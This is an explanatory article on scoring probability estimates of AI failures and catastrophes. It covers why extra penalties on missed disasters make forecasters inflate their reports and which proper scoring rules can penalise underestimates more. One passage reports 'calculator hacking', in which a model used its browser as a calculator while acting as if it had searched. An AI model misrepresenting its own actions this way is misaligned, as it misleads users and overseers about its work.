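# Scoring AI catastrophe probability estimates when underestimation costs more than overestimation

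## What is being scored when someone estimates the probability of an AI failure?

An estimate of the probability of an AI failure is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely an AI system is to cause a specified harm. Developers make such estimates before they release a model, forecasters make them in surveys and on prediction websites, and algorithms compute them from samples of a model's output. The harm can range from a chatbot's abusive reply to the death of much of humanity. Statisticians judge these estimates with scoring rules, formulas that compare a stated probability with what later happened.

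Understating an AI risk usually does more damage than overstating it, so an evaluator has reason to adjust these formulas to penalize low estimates more than high ones. But a forecaster who knows about the extra penalty may have reason to exaggerate the risk. Whether an evaluator can add the penalty without encouraging exaggeration depends partly on mathematics and partly on what sort of number the forecaster has supplied.

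This section distinguishes three quantities. The report, r, is the probability someone states. The belief, p, is the probability that person actually holds. The true frequency, q, is the rate at which the event occurs, where such a rate exists. An algorithm has no private belief to conceal, so the relevant comparison is between r and q.

### Rates, incidents and catastrophes

Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may give a harmful answer on a later attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When the researchers took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B (a small model from Meta) answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request at random,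 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Each request has a true frequency of harmful answers, q, and the observed frequency approaches q as more answers are sampled.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used measured rates of this sort as forecasts that they could check. They took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind was the forecast for it. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after release but before looking at the outcomes, then ran the same graders on real traffic. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The least accurate forecast was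 for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2.

Even here, q is a little less reliable than it looks, because it is the rate at which a grading model flags replies, and graders make mistakes. Measurement also stops working when failures become very rare. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of one million.

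Serious incidents usually have no measurable rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, taken in May and June 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Nobody will ever observe a frequency of 62%, because the period will happen only once, but the event will either happen or not. Many similar questions close much sooner. In *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), for instance, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 0.4% chance of such an event occurring before 2025, and the answer was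 no. With a few hundred closed questions of this sort, an evaluator can compare the estimates with what happened.

Some probability estimates are calculated from several other estimates. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes nine models of AI-aided cyberattack. Each multiplies the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success to produce claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". Experts answer narrow questions, and the modellers combine the answers. One commenter objected that experts who agree on the narrow facts may still reject the final figure, in which case the model hides their disagreement. If so, a score for that figure evaluates the model's structure at least as much as the experts' judgement.

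Estimates for one-off global catastrophes are even harder to score. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2030 and 10% by 2100; if it progresses slowly, the figures are 0.08% and 2%. Less formal estimates span nearly the whole range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is 10% to 20%, as saying that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the estimates, and if it doesn't, that single outcome is consistent with estimates of both 1% and 20%.

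The word "catastrophe" does not reliably identify the event whose probability is being estimated. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Damage of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic in that survey, but the other survey used $100 billion as its threshold for a major harm event, so the two surveys' catastrophe figures cannot be compared.

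Some estimates are not numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). No formula can score "low" until someone assigns it a probability. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* uses the history of nuclear power to argue for assigning one. The first probabilistic study of reactor safety, in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the American regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But its numbers let critics challenge specific assumptions, and regulators went on to set a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

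### Unequal costs, and reasons to shade

Angell and colleagues calculate that a model answering a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time, will produce one harmful output a day on average. A developer who estimates the rate at a tenth of that will prepare for one every ten days. Underestimating matters more when the harms are larger, because a low estimate can leave a dangerous system running without protection, and some losses are permanent.

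Overestimates also do harm, mostly through delay and wasted precaution. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, mention false alarms and misdirected auditing effort. According to MIT, most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action, so someone who believes the chance is 1% but reports 10% might trigger expensive precautions for little benefit. It is reasonable to assume that underestimates do more harm when the possible outcomes are severe and irreversible, but this is not true of every use, and Parulekar and Liu allow for some in which false alarms matter more.

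Because reports influence decisions, people with a stake in a decision may have a reason to shade their reports. A developer that wants to release a system gains from deflation, which means reporting a lower risk than it believes. MIT notes that any single developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. A campaigner who wants restraint gains from inflation, which means reporting a higher risk than they believe. These incentives don't show that any particular person shades their reports, and outsiders can rarely tell. When the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low, it concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. That finding concerns the evidence and doesn't establish what anyone at the company believed. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*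 (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) describes a report in this general situation as "paid for twice", once by the score and once by the approval it triggers. The effect of the score alone needs to be understood before the effect of the approval.

### The honest report

A scoring rule S(r, y) assigns a penalty to a reported probability r once the outcome y is known, where y is 1 if the failure occurred and 0 if it did not. A rule is proper if a forecaster with belief p minimizes their expected penalty by reporting r = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software package, gives these definitions and the two standard examples. The Brier score is the squared difference (r − y)². The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is −ln r if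 the failure occurs and −ln(1 − r) if it does not.

Plausible scoring rules can fail the test. Suppose an evaluator scores forecasts by the absolute difference between r and y, lower scores being better. A forecaster who believes the probability is 2% then expects a score of 0.02(1 − r) + 0.98r, which equals 0.02 + 0.96r. This is smallest at r = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting 0% instead of 2%. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, includes the general version as an exercise.

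Squaring the distance repairs the fault. Under the Brier score the expected penalty is

E(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report r, and (r − p)² is zero only when r = p. Honestly reporting p therefore gives the lowest expected penalty, and any other report increases it by (r − p)². For the log score, setting the derivative of the expected penalty, −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), to zero also gives r = p.

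That price is the regret, the extra expected penalty for reporting r when the belief is p:

p[S(r, 1) − S(p, 1)] + (1 − p)[S(r, 0) − S(p, 0)].

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the same expression with the signs reversed, for scores where higher is better. The regret of any proper scoring rule is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent line.

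A forecaster might believe that a deployed system has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident this year and consider reporting 0.2%, 2% or 20%.

| Rule | Report | Penalty if incident | Penalty if none | Expected penalty | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.2% | 0.996 | 0.000004 | 0.0199 | 0.0003 |
| Brier | 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Brier | 20% | 0.640 | 0.04 | 0.0520 | 0.0324 |
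| Log | 0.2% | 6.215 | 0.002 | 0.1263 | 0.0282 |
| Log | 2% | 3.912 | 0.020 | 0.0980 | 0 |
| Log | 20% | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.2509 | 0.1528 |

An honest report has the lowest expected penalty under both rules, but a forecaster who puts the risk at 2% also believes there is a 98% chance that nothing happens, and in that case a report of 0.2% scores better. Under the Brier score, one incident cancels the lead that the lower report gains over about 90 forecasts without an incident. This matters a good deal for incidents that happen a few times a decade, but hardly at all for measured rates, where Williams and colleagues had some 700,000 replies to count.

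A long run of forecasts also makes it possible to test calibration. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that events given a probability of 2% happen 2% of the time. If 2% of all deployed systems cause an incident, a forecaster who reports 2% for every system is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness, meaning the use of probabilities near 0 or 1 where the evidence allows.

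### Absolute and relative error

Both dishonest reports in the table have the same relative error, a factor of ten, but the low one has an absolute error of 1.8 percentage points and the high one 18. The choice between relative and absolute error can reverse the answer to whether a score penalizes underestimates more than overestimates.

If the true probability is 2%, reports of 0.2% and 20% are both wrong by a factor of ten. The high report has 100 times the Brier regret of the low one and 5.4 times the log regret, so both standard rules penalize the underestimate less. Reports of 0.2% and 3.8% are instead wrong by the same absolute amount, and their Brier regrets are identical. Under the log score, the low report's regret is 0.0282, which is 5.3 times the high report's 0.0053. Whether the log score penalizes underestimation more than overestimation therefore depends on whether equal errors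 are defined by ratio or by absolute difference.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts show the same pattern in real data. The forecast for calculator hacking was 33.5 cases per 100,000 too low. For harassment, Williams and colleagues forecast 36.5 per 100,000 and found 63.4, a shortfall of 26.9. The absolute errors are similar, but the calculator hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and the harassment forecast by a factor of 1.7. If we use the observed rate as p, the Brier regret for calculator hacking is about one and a half times that for harassment, and the log regret is about nine times as large.

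For rare model failures, most researchers favour relative error. Williams and colleagues say they care more about large multiplicative misses than absolute frequency, and Parulekar and Liu want a given multiplicative miss to count about equally whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. An absolute measure would give almost no weight to a miss at either rate. But for a fixed loss, expected harm is proportional to absolute probability, so underestimating by one percentage point leaves out as much expected harm at 50% as at 1%. Relative error is also less useful for large probabilities, since nobody can overestimate a 62% chance tenfold. The catastrophe forecasts for 2030 are an awkward intermediate case, because the experts' 0.08% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point but by a factor of more than twelve.

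The demand for a score that is hard on underestimates is ambiguous in a second way. It may mean a heavier penalty when the disaster happens, or a heavier penalty when the report is below the forecaster's belief. Under the Brier score, the honest forecaster in the table receives a penalty of 0.96 if the incident occurs and 0.0004 if it does not, a ratio of about 2,400, even though the report matches the forecaster's belief. Yet the Brier score has equal regret for reports equally far above and below the belief, so a rule can penalize forecasters heavily after a disaster without being harsher on low reports than on high ones.

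The formula uses only the report r and the outcome y, so an evaluator cannot directly penalise a forecaster for reporting a probability below their belief p. The evaluator can still choose S so that regret rises faster as r moves below p than as it moves above. Multiplying the penalty whenever a disaster occurs is different, because it enlarges only one of the two terms in the expected penalty, and the report that minimises their sum may no longer be p.

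## What happens if missed disasters are simply given a heavier penalty?

Suppose an evaluator multiplies the penalty by a number k greater than 1 if the disaster occurs, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A forecaster who gave a low probability before a disaster then receives k times the original penalty. This moves the forecaster's best report away from p.

Under a Brier score weighted in this way, a forecaster with belief p who reports r expects a penalty of

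E(r) = kp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Setting the derivative, −2kp(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r, to zero gives

r = kp/(kp + 1 − p).

The weighted log score has a different expected penalty, −kp ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its derivative, −kp/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), is still zero at the same r. When k is 1, the formula gives r = p. For any larger k, the best report is higher than the forecaster's belief unless the forecaster is certain.

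A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% should report 0.1/1.09, or about 9.2%, when k is 10, and 1/1.99, or about 50%, when k is 100. Out of 1,000 cases with a 1% risk, about 10 end in disaster and 990 do not. If each disaster counts ten times, the weighted record has 100 disasters and 990 quiet cases. The forecaster scores best by reporting the frequency of disasters in that weighted record, which is 100 out of 1,090, or 9.2%.

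| Belief p | Best report, k = 10 | Best report, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The report with the best expected score has k times the odds of the forecaster's actual belief. For very small risks, this is nearly the same as multiplying the probability by k. Larger risks rise by a smaller factor, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

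Choosing some other proper rule to start from doesn't help. For any scoring rule S, the weighted expected penalty is

kp S(r, 1) + (1 − p) S(r, 0).

Dividing by kp + 1 − p, which does not depend on r, turns this into the ordinary expected penalty of someone whose belief is kp/(kp + 1 − p). If S is proper, that person does best by reporting their belief, so the real forecaster does best by reporting the same number. Multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper, a general result that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) credit to Gneiting and Ranjan in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. The forecaster then does best by multiplying their probabilities by the weights and rescaling them to sum to one. In the extreme case, where the evaluator scores only the disasters, the best report is always 100%.

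The weighted Brier score also fails to do what its designer wanted, because in expectation it doesn't penalize a report below the best report, r\*, more than one equally far above it. Its expected penalty is a constant plus (kp + 1 − p)(r − r\*)². With k = 10 and a belief of 1%, the extra weight moves r\* from 1% to 9.2%, so an honest report of 1% has the same expected penalty as a report of 17.3%.

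### Undoing the tilt

An evaluator might reply that none of this matters, because the tilt is predictable. Anyone who knows k can recover the belief from the report:

p = r/(r + k(1 − r)).

A report of 9.2% under k = 10 becomes 1% again. The tilt never changes the order of two forecasts, so it destroys no information. The evaluator could even do the tilting, by asking for p, converting it to r and applying the weighted penalty to r, and then the forecaster would have no reason to report anything but p. (The combined procedure is a proper scoring rule, though no longer the simple one that the evaluator proposed.)

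Medical statisticians routinely make this kind of correction. Flores, Smith and colleagues note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) that developers often train diagnostic models on data in which the disease is more common than among real patients. The model's probabilities are then too high, and multiplying the odds by a known factor corrects them.

The formula also predicts quite accurately what happens to real models. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) describes models built to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant. The training data covered 2,695 women, of whom 518 had malignant tumours. The researchers balanced the two groups by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or generating artificial malignant ones. Balancing gives each malignant case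 about 4.2 times the influence of a benign one, so k is about 4.2 and the estimated odds should be 4.2 times too high, which adds 1.44 to the log odds. In 674 other patients, the log odds from models trained on balanced data needed downward corrections of between 1.32 and 1.50, while those from models trained on the unaltered data needed almost none.

Balancing did not help the models tell malignant tumours from benign ones. The balanced models caught more cancers at the usual cut-off of 50%, but the researchers got similar results by keeping the original model and lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. The defence therefore works well for a reader who knows about the tilt and needs only one yes-or-no decision.

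The case for a heavier penalty is much weaker when readers take the number at face value. If doctors had used the balanced models' probabilities as they stood, and operated on or referred patients above a threshold of 30% or more, the result would have been worse than treating nobody, once the harm of unnecessary treatment was counted. Raising the forecasts can also make a cautious reader allow for the same loss twice. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) gives the example of a fisherman who stays ashore when the chance of a storm exceeds 25% and a restaurant owner who cuts staff when it exceeds 75%. Both thresholds already reflect what each person stands to lose. If the forecaster believes the chance is 10% but reports 52.6% because k is 10, the fisherman stays ashore and loses a day's catch, though he would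 have gone out if he had been given an honest forecast.

Inversion also assumes that every forecaster has fully inflated their estimate in response to the penalty. Some won't have understood the incentive, and others will prefer to be honest. If an evaluator applies the k = 10 correction to an honest report of 1%, the result is about 0.1%. This is the kind of underestimate the penalty was meant to prevent, and the evaluator couldn't detect the mistake from the report alone.

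Pooling reports causes more trouble. Three people who all believe 1%, but who answer under k = 1, 10 and 100, will report 1%, 9.2% and 50.3%. The average is 20%, and their apparent disagreement comes entirely from the scoring. Even when everyone faces the same k, the evaluator has to invert each report before averaging. Suppose two experts believe 0.1% and 10%, an average of about 5%. Under k = 100 they report 9.1% and 91.7%, which average 50.4%, and inverting that average gives only 1%. Anyone who collects published estimates of AI risk from several surveys and forecasting sites would therefore need each source's k and the individual answers.

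Inferring a forecaster's belief from a report near 100% magnifies small errors. Under k = 100, a forecaster who rounds to the nearest whole percentage and reports 99% could believe anything from 40% to 67%. The problem also affects forecasts of rare disasters, because a catastrophe may be thousands of times as harmful as a false alarm, and if an evaluator sets k accordingly, even small beliefs will produce reports near 100%. With k = 10,000, a belief of 1% becomes a report of 99%, and after rounding, that report could come from any belief between 0.65% and 1.95%. Forecasters could avoid this by reporting odds or more decimal places, if their judgement is that precise.

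Engineers who train classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, often use the tilt on purpose. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they may multiply the penalty on missed cases by 99 during training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared this method with training on an ordinary loss and adjusting the predictions for the 99-to-1 weighting afterwards. On chest X-rays, the second method had a lower weighted loss at every stage of training and in every run, even though the first was trained on that loss. They found the same pattern in a standard image-recognition task.

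Their explanation is that the loss function used in training determines both what a model should output given what it has learned and how much it gains by learning more. A heavy weight still produces the right output for what the model has learned, but it reduces the gain from learning more. With a weight of 99, beliefs of 10% and 50% lead to predictions of 92% and 99%, so a model gains little from finding out which belief is right. Converting the predictions back into beliefs afterwards cannot restore what the model never learned. Human forecasters might also put less effort into distinguishing moderate risks under such a score, though Autor and colleagues tested only machines.

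### Biased forecasts in economics

Economists have studied the reverse problem. They had decades of forecasts that consistently erred in one direction, and wanted to know whether the forecasters were incompetent or responding sensibly to unequal costs. Most of these forecasts are single figures, such as next quarter's growth rate, rather than probabilities. Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969, observed that errors in economics and management often cost more in one direction than the other, and suggested adding a constant to the prediction to allow for this. For example, a shop that loses more from empty shelves than from unsold stock should order more than it expects to sell.

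However, the best adjustment often varies from one forecast to another. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction under Asymmetric Loss*, considered a forecaster who is penalized a for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and b for each unit by which it falls short. The best forecast is the value that the outcome has probability a/(a + b) of falling below. If a is nine times b, that is the 90th percentile, which for a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The right amount of bias therefore varies with the forecaster's uncertainty, so an outsider cannot remove it by subtracting the average error.

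*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) tested whether unequal penalties for overprediction and underprediction could explain the errors of American professional forecasters. It used predictions of output growth in current prices from a quarterly survey that began in 1968, limited to the 108 forecasters who had taken part at least 20 times. Of these, 90 had predicted too little growth on average. A standard test, which assumes equal penalties, rejected rationality for 29 of the 108 at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about five rejections.

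The researchers then dropped the assumption that overestimates and underestimates are equally bad. They multiplied the squared error by α when growth exceeded the forecast and by 1 − α when it fell short, and estimated α for each person from the data. For a yes-or-no event, this loss is the weighted Brier score with k = α/(1 − α). They tested whether a single value of α could account for all of a forecaster's errors. Someone who considers one kind of error worse should lean in the same direction regardless of recent news, whereas someone who ignores useful information will seem to need different values of α after good and bad quarters.

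When α was free to vary, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, roughly what chance would produce. The explanation didn't require extreme preferences, since most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5. A value of 0.4 means that a forecaster treats predicting too much growth as one and a half times as bad as predicting too little. In a second, much smaller survey, academics weighted the two errors more equally than forecasters in industry or banking did, as one would expect if academics have less at stake, but only six academics were in the sample.

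These results don't prove that the forecasters were rational. Elliott and colleagues warn that their test has little power with so few forecasts per person, so it could easily miss incompetence. The standard test can also pass a careless forecaster whose mistakes happen to cancel the bias that their loss function would justify. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) introduced this method of estimating α, and Grolmusz's doctoral thesis (2023) reports a "serious identification problem" with it.

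Unequal costs can explain a forecasting bias in either direction, so the bias by itself is poor evidence of what the costs were. *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2022) cites findings that the International Monetary Fund and the OECD predicted budget deficits that were too large for Japan, Britain and Italy, but too small for Canada. It also cites researchers who found that growth forecasts were too high, including one team that took this as a sign that policymakers feared underprediction more than overprediction.

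The same ambiguity would affect a forecaster of AI incidents who says 9.2% every time when incidents follow 1% of deployments. The forecaster might believe 9.2% and be badly wrong, or correctly believe 1% but treat a missed incident as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The record fits both explanations equally well, and more forecasts of the same kind would not separate them. Elliott and colleagues therefore want economists to collect data on how much forecasters lose from errors in each direction.

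## Can a proper rule punish underestimates more than overestimates?

A proper rule can punish underestimates more than overestimates, within limits. Multiplying a proper rule's penalty for disasters makes it improper, because the penalty for the other outcome has to change to match. Suppose a forecaster raises a report slightly from r. The penalty falls if the event occurs and rises if it doesn't. Someone who believes r must not gain from the change, so r times the fall has to equal (1 − r) times the rise. At a report of 1%, the fall must be 99 times the rise.

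An evaluator cannot change that ratio without making the rule improper, but can make both changes large at some values of r and small at others. This is enough to penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

### The weight function

Two old theorems give the full extent of this freedom. Savage's theorem, from 1971, concerns H(p), the penalty that a forecaster with belief p expects from an honest report. For any fixed report r, the expected penalty pS(r, 1) + (1 − p)S(r, 0) is a straight line when plotted against p. If the rule is proper, that line touches H at p = r, where the report is honest, and never goes below it. H therefore bends downwards like an arch, and the regret is the vertical gap between the line and the arch. The converse also holds, as Reid and Williamson (2009) show in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*. Any arch-shaped H produces a proper rule,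 whose penalties are the heights of the tangent line at its two ends:

S(r, 1) = H(r) + (1 − r)H′(r)
S(r, 0) = H(r) − rH′(r).

For example, H(p) = p(1 − p) gives the Brier score, which has a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. The regret is the Bregman divergence of −H, which is convex.

Schervish's theorem shows that the same rules can be built from simple pieces. Each piece has a cut-off c between 0 and 1. The forecaster gets a penalty of 1 − c if the event occurs after a report of c or less, a penalty of c if it fails to occur after a report above c, and no penalty otherwise. A forecaster with belief p expects a penalty of (1 − c)p for a report of c or less and c(1 − p) for a report above c. The first penalty minus the second is p − c, so the forecaster should report above c if p is above c, and below c if p is below c. A report on the wrong side of c has a regret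 of |c − p|, however far past c it is.

An evaluator can now add up these simple rules over all cut-offs, giving each one a non-negative weight w(c). The total penalties are

S(r, 1) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, for c from r to 1
S(r, 0) = ∫ c w(c) dc, for c from 0 to r.

Every piece is proper, so the total is proper too, and it is strictly proper if no interval of cut-offs has zero weight. Only the cut-offs between p and r add to the regret, because for all the others the report is on the right side:

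regret = ∫ |c − p| w(c) dc, for c between p and r.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill found this representation for smooth rules in 1966. Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) extended it to essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no event. The weight is also the curvature of Savage's arch, w = −H″. It is constant for the Brier score, and for the log score it is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is very large near 0 and 1. (Each cut-off can stand for the probability at which some user would act, which is one way to choose the weights.)

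The weight w(r) is also the rate at which S(r, 1) − S(r, 0), or how much worse the forecaster does if the event occurs than if it doesn't, shrinks as the report rises. Lowering a report from 1% to 0.1% widens this gap by 0.018 under the Brier score, the same as lowering it from 50% to 49.1%. Under the log score, the first change widens the gap by 2.3 and the second by 0.04. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) therefore describe the choice of rule as a value judgement. Choosing the log score over the Brier score means treating 1% and 0.1% as quite different probabilities rather than as nearly the same.

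Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, proposed a convenient family of weights modelled on the beta distribution:

w(c) = c^(a−1) (1 − c)^(b−1).

Setting a = b = 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, and a = b = 0 gives the log score. When a and b are equal, the weight is symmetric about one half. Elliott and colleagues point out that all the popular rules have this symmetry, and see no obvious reason why it should suit every problem. Unequal values of a and b shift the weight towards 0 or 1.

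Giving more weight to some probabilities than others can change what a model learns. Buja and colleagues trained decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to estimate diabetes risk from 752 medical records. With a constant weight, the first question was about blood sugar and split the records 62% to 38%. With a = 1 and b = 31, which puts nearly all the weight on low probabilities, the first question separated out the 8% of people with the lowest body mass, of whom under 2% had diabetes. Later questions separated more low-risk groups, one at a time. The two trees misclassified almost the same share of people, 22% and 23%.

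### Equal distances

Suppose two reports miss the belief p by the same distance, one below it and one above. For each cut-off between the low report and p, at a distance u below p, there is one between p and the high report at the same distance above p. The first adds u × w(p − u) to the low report's regret, and the second adds u × w(p + u) to the high report's regret. If w decreases, the first amount is larger at every u, so the underestimate has the higher regret. If w is constant, as it is for the Brier score, the two reports have equal regret.

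A strictly proper rule can penalize underestimates much more than overestimates of the same size. The log score's weight falls steeply as the probability rises from zero, which is why a report of 0.2% had a higher log regret than one of 3.8% when the belief was 2%. For a belief of 1%, a report of 0.1% has 5.4 times the log regret of a report of 1.9%. With the steeper weight 1/c², the ratio is 40.

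However, the log score penalizes underestimates more than overestimates only when the probability is small, because its weight falls until c reaches one half and then rises. For a belief of 62%, the experts' median for a major AI harm by 2050, a report of 82% has about 1.4 times the log regret of a report of 42%. To penalize underestimates more across the whole range, an evaluator needs a weight that keeps falling as c rises to 1. The simplest is 1/c, which gives a report of 42% about 1.6 times the regret of a report of 82%.

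### Equal ratios

When an evaluator measures errors by ratio, the weight has to fall steeply to punish underestimates more than overestimates, because a tenfold overestimate is much further from the truth in absolute terms than a tenfold underestimate.

Consider the weights w(c) = c^(−α), where a larger α means a steeper fall. Suppose one report is m times too high and another is m times too low. Writing each cut-off as c = pu turns the regret of the high report into

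p^(2−α) ∫ (u − 1) u^(−α) du, for u from 1 to m,

and the regret of the low report into

p^(2−α) ∫ (1 − u) u^(−α) du, for u from 1/m to 1.

Replacing u with 1/v in the second integral gives it the same limits as the first:

p^(2−α) ∫ (v − 1) v^(α−3) dv, for v from 1 to m.

The two integrands now differ only in their powers, α − 3 for the underestimate and −α for the overestimate. The ratio of the first to the second is v^(2α−3), where v is greater than 1. If α is above 3/2, this ratio is greater than 1 throughout the range of integration, so the rule penalizes the underestimate more for every error factor m. If α is below 3/2, it penalizes the overestimate more, and at exactly 3/2 the penalties are equal. Parulekar and Liu prove this as a lemma and also show that, above 3/2, the ratio of the underestimate's penalty to the overestimate's grows with m.

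The threshold is α = 3/2 because the weight then offsets the larger penalty that distance and width produce on the high side. For any v > 1, a cut-off at vp is v times as far from p as one at p/v, and a band of cut-offs around it covering, say, 1% of its value is v² times as wide. Together these factors multiply the high side's penalty by v³ relative to the low side's. The weight multiplies the low side's penalty by v^(2α) relative to the high side's, because the two cut-offs differ by a factor of v². The two effects cancel when 2α = 3.

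The following table compares the regret of an underestimate with that of an overestimate by the same factor, for small p.

| Weight | Rule | Off by a factor of 1.1 | Off by a factor of 2 | Off by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant (α = 0) | Brier | 1 to 1.21 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 100 |
| 1/c (α = 1) | log, approximately | 1 to 1.07 | 1 to 1.6 | 1 to 4.8 |
| c^(−3/2) | balanced | equal | equal | equal |
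| 1/c² (α = 2) | Itakura–Saito | 1.07 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 1/c³ (α = 3) | | 1.21 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

Replacing α with 3 − α swaps the two integrals, so the bottom half of the table mirrors the top. The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor that the weight 1/c penalizes overestimates more than underestimates.

For any α between 0 and 3/2, the rule penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate at the same distance, but less than an overestimate by the same factor. The log score falls in this range when p is small, so which error it penalizes more depends on whether the evaluator compares errors by distance or by factor.

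Machine learning already has a rule that is almost balanced for rare events. Buja and colleagues derived it from boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The penalty is √((1 − r)/r) if the event occurs and √(r/(1 − r)) if it doesn't, and the weight is proportional to (c(1 − c))^(−3/2). If the odds in the report are k times the odds in the belief, the regret works out as

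√(p(1 − p)) × (√k + 1/√k − 2).

This expression stays the same when k is replaced by 1/k, so the expected boosting loss is the same for odds that are ten times too high as for odds that are ten times too low, whatever p is. For rare events, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the same is almost true of probabilities.

### Why small errors cost the same on both sides

The table also shows that, under any of these rules, the extra penalty for underestimating disappears as errors shrink. Itakura–Saito penalizes an underestimate by a factor of ten 4.8 times as much as an overestimate by the same factor, but for a factor of 1.1 the penalty is only 7% larger.

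This happens with any weight that is continuous and positive at p. A short enough interval around p leaves the weight no room to change, so the rule behaves there like a Brier score multiplied by a constant. Reid and Williamson expand the regret as a series in the size of the error:

regret = ½w(p)(r − p)² + ⅓w′(p)(r − p)³ + …

The first term is the same for low and high reports. The second has opposite signs for the two, but it shrinks faster as the error gets smaller, so the ratio of the two penalties tends to 1. No rule of this kind can therefore penalize every underestimate, for example, twice as much as the matching overestimate.

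A weight with a sudden drop does a little better, but only at one point. Suppose w is 10 below a cut-off of 1% and 1 above it. If a forecaster believes the probability is exactly 1%, any underestimate produces ten times the regret of an equally large overestimate. If the forecaster believes it is 2%, errors of less than a percentage point produce the same regret in both directions. The evaluator would have to know the forecaster's belief beforehand to put the drop in the right place.

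Parulekar and Liu suggest working around the problem by choosing the smallest error factor that matters and the ratio of penalties wanted there, then searching numerically for the α that produces that ratio. Larger errors will have at least the same ratio, because the asymmetry grows with the error. An α of about 2.25 penalizes twofold underestimates twice as much as twofold overestimates, and tenfold underestimates about ten times as much as tenfold overestimates.

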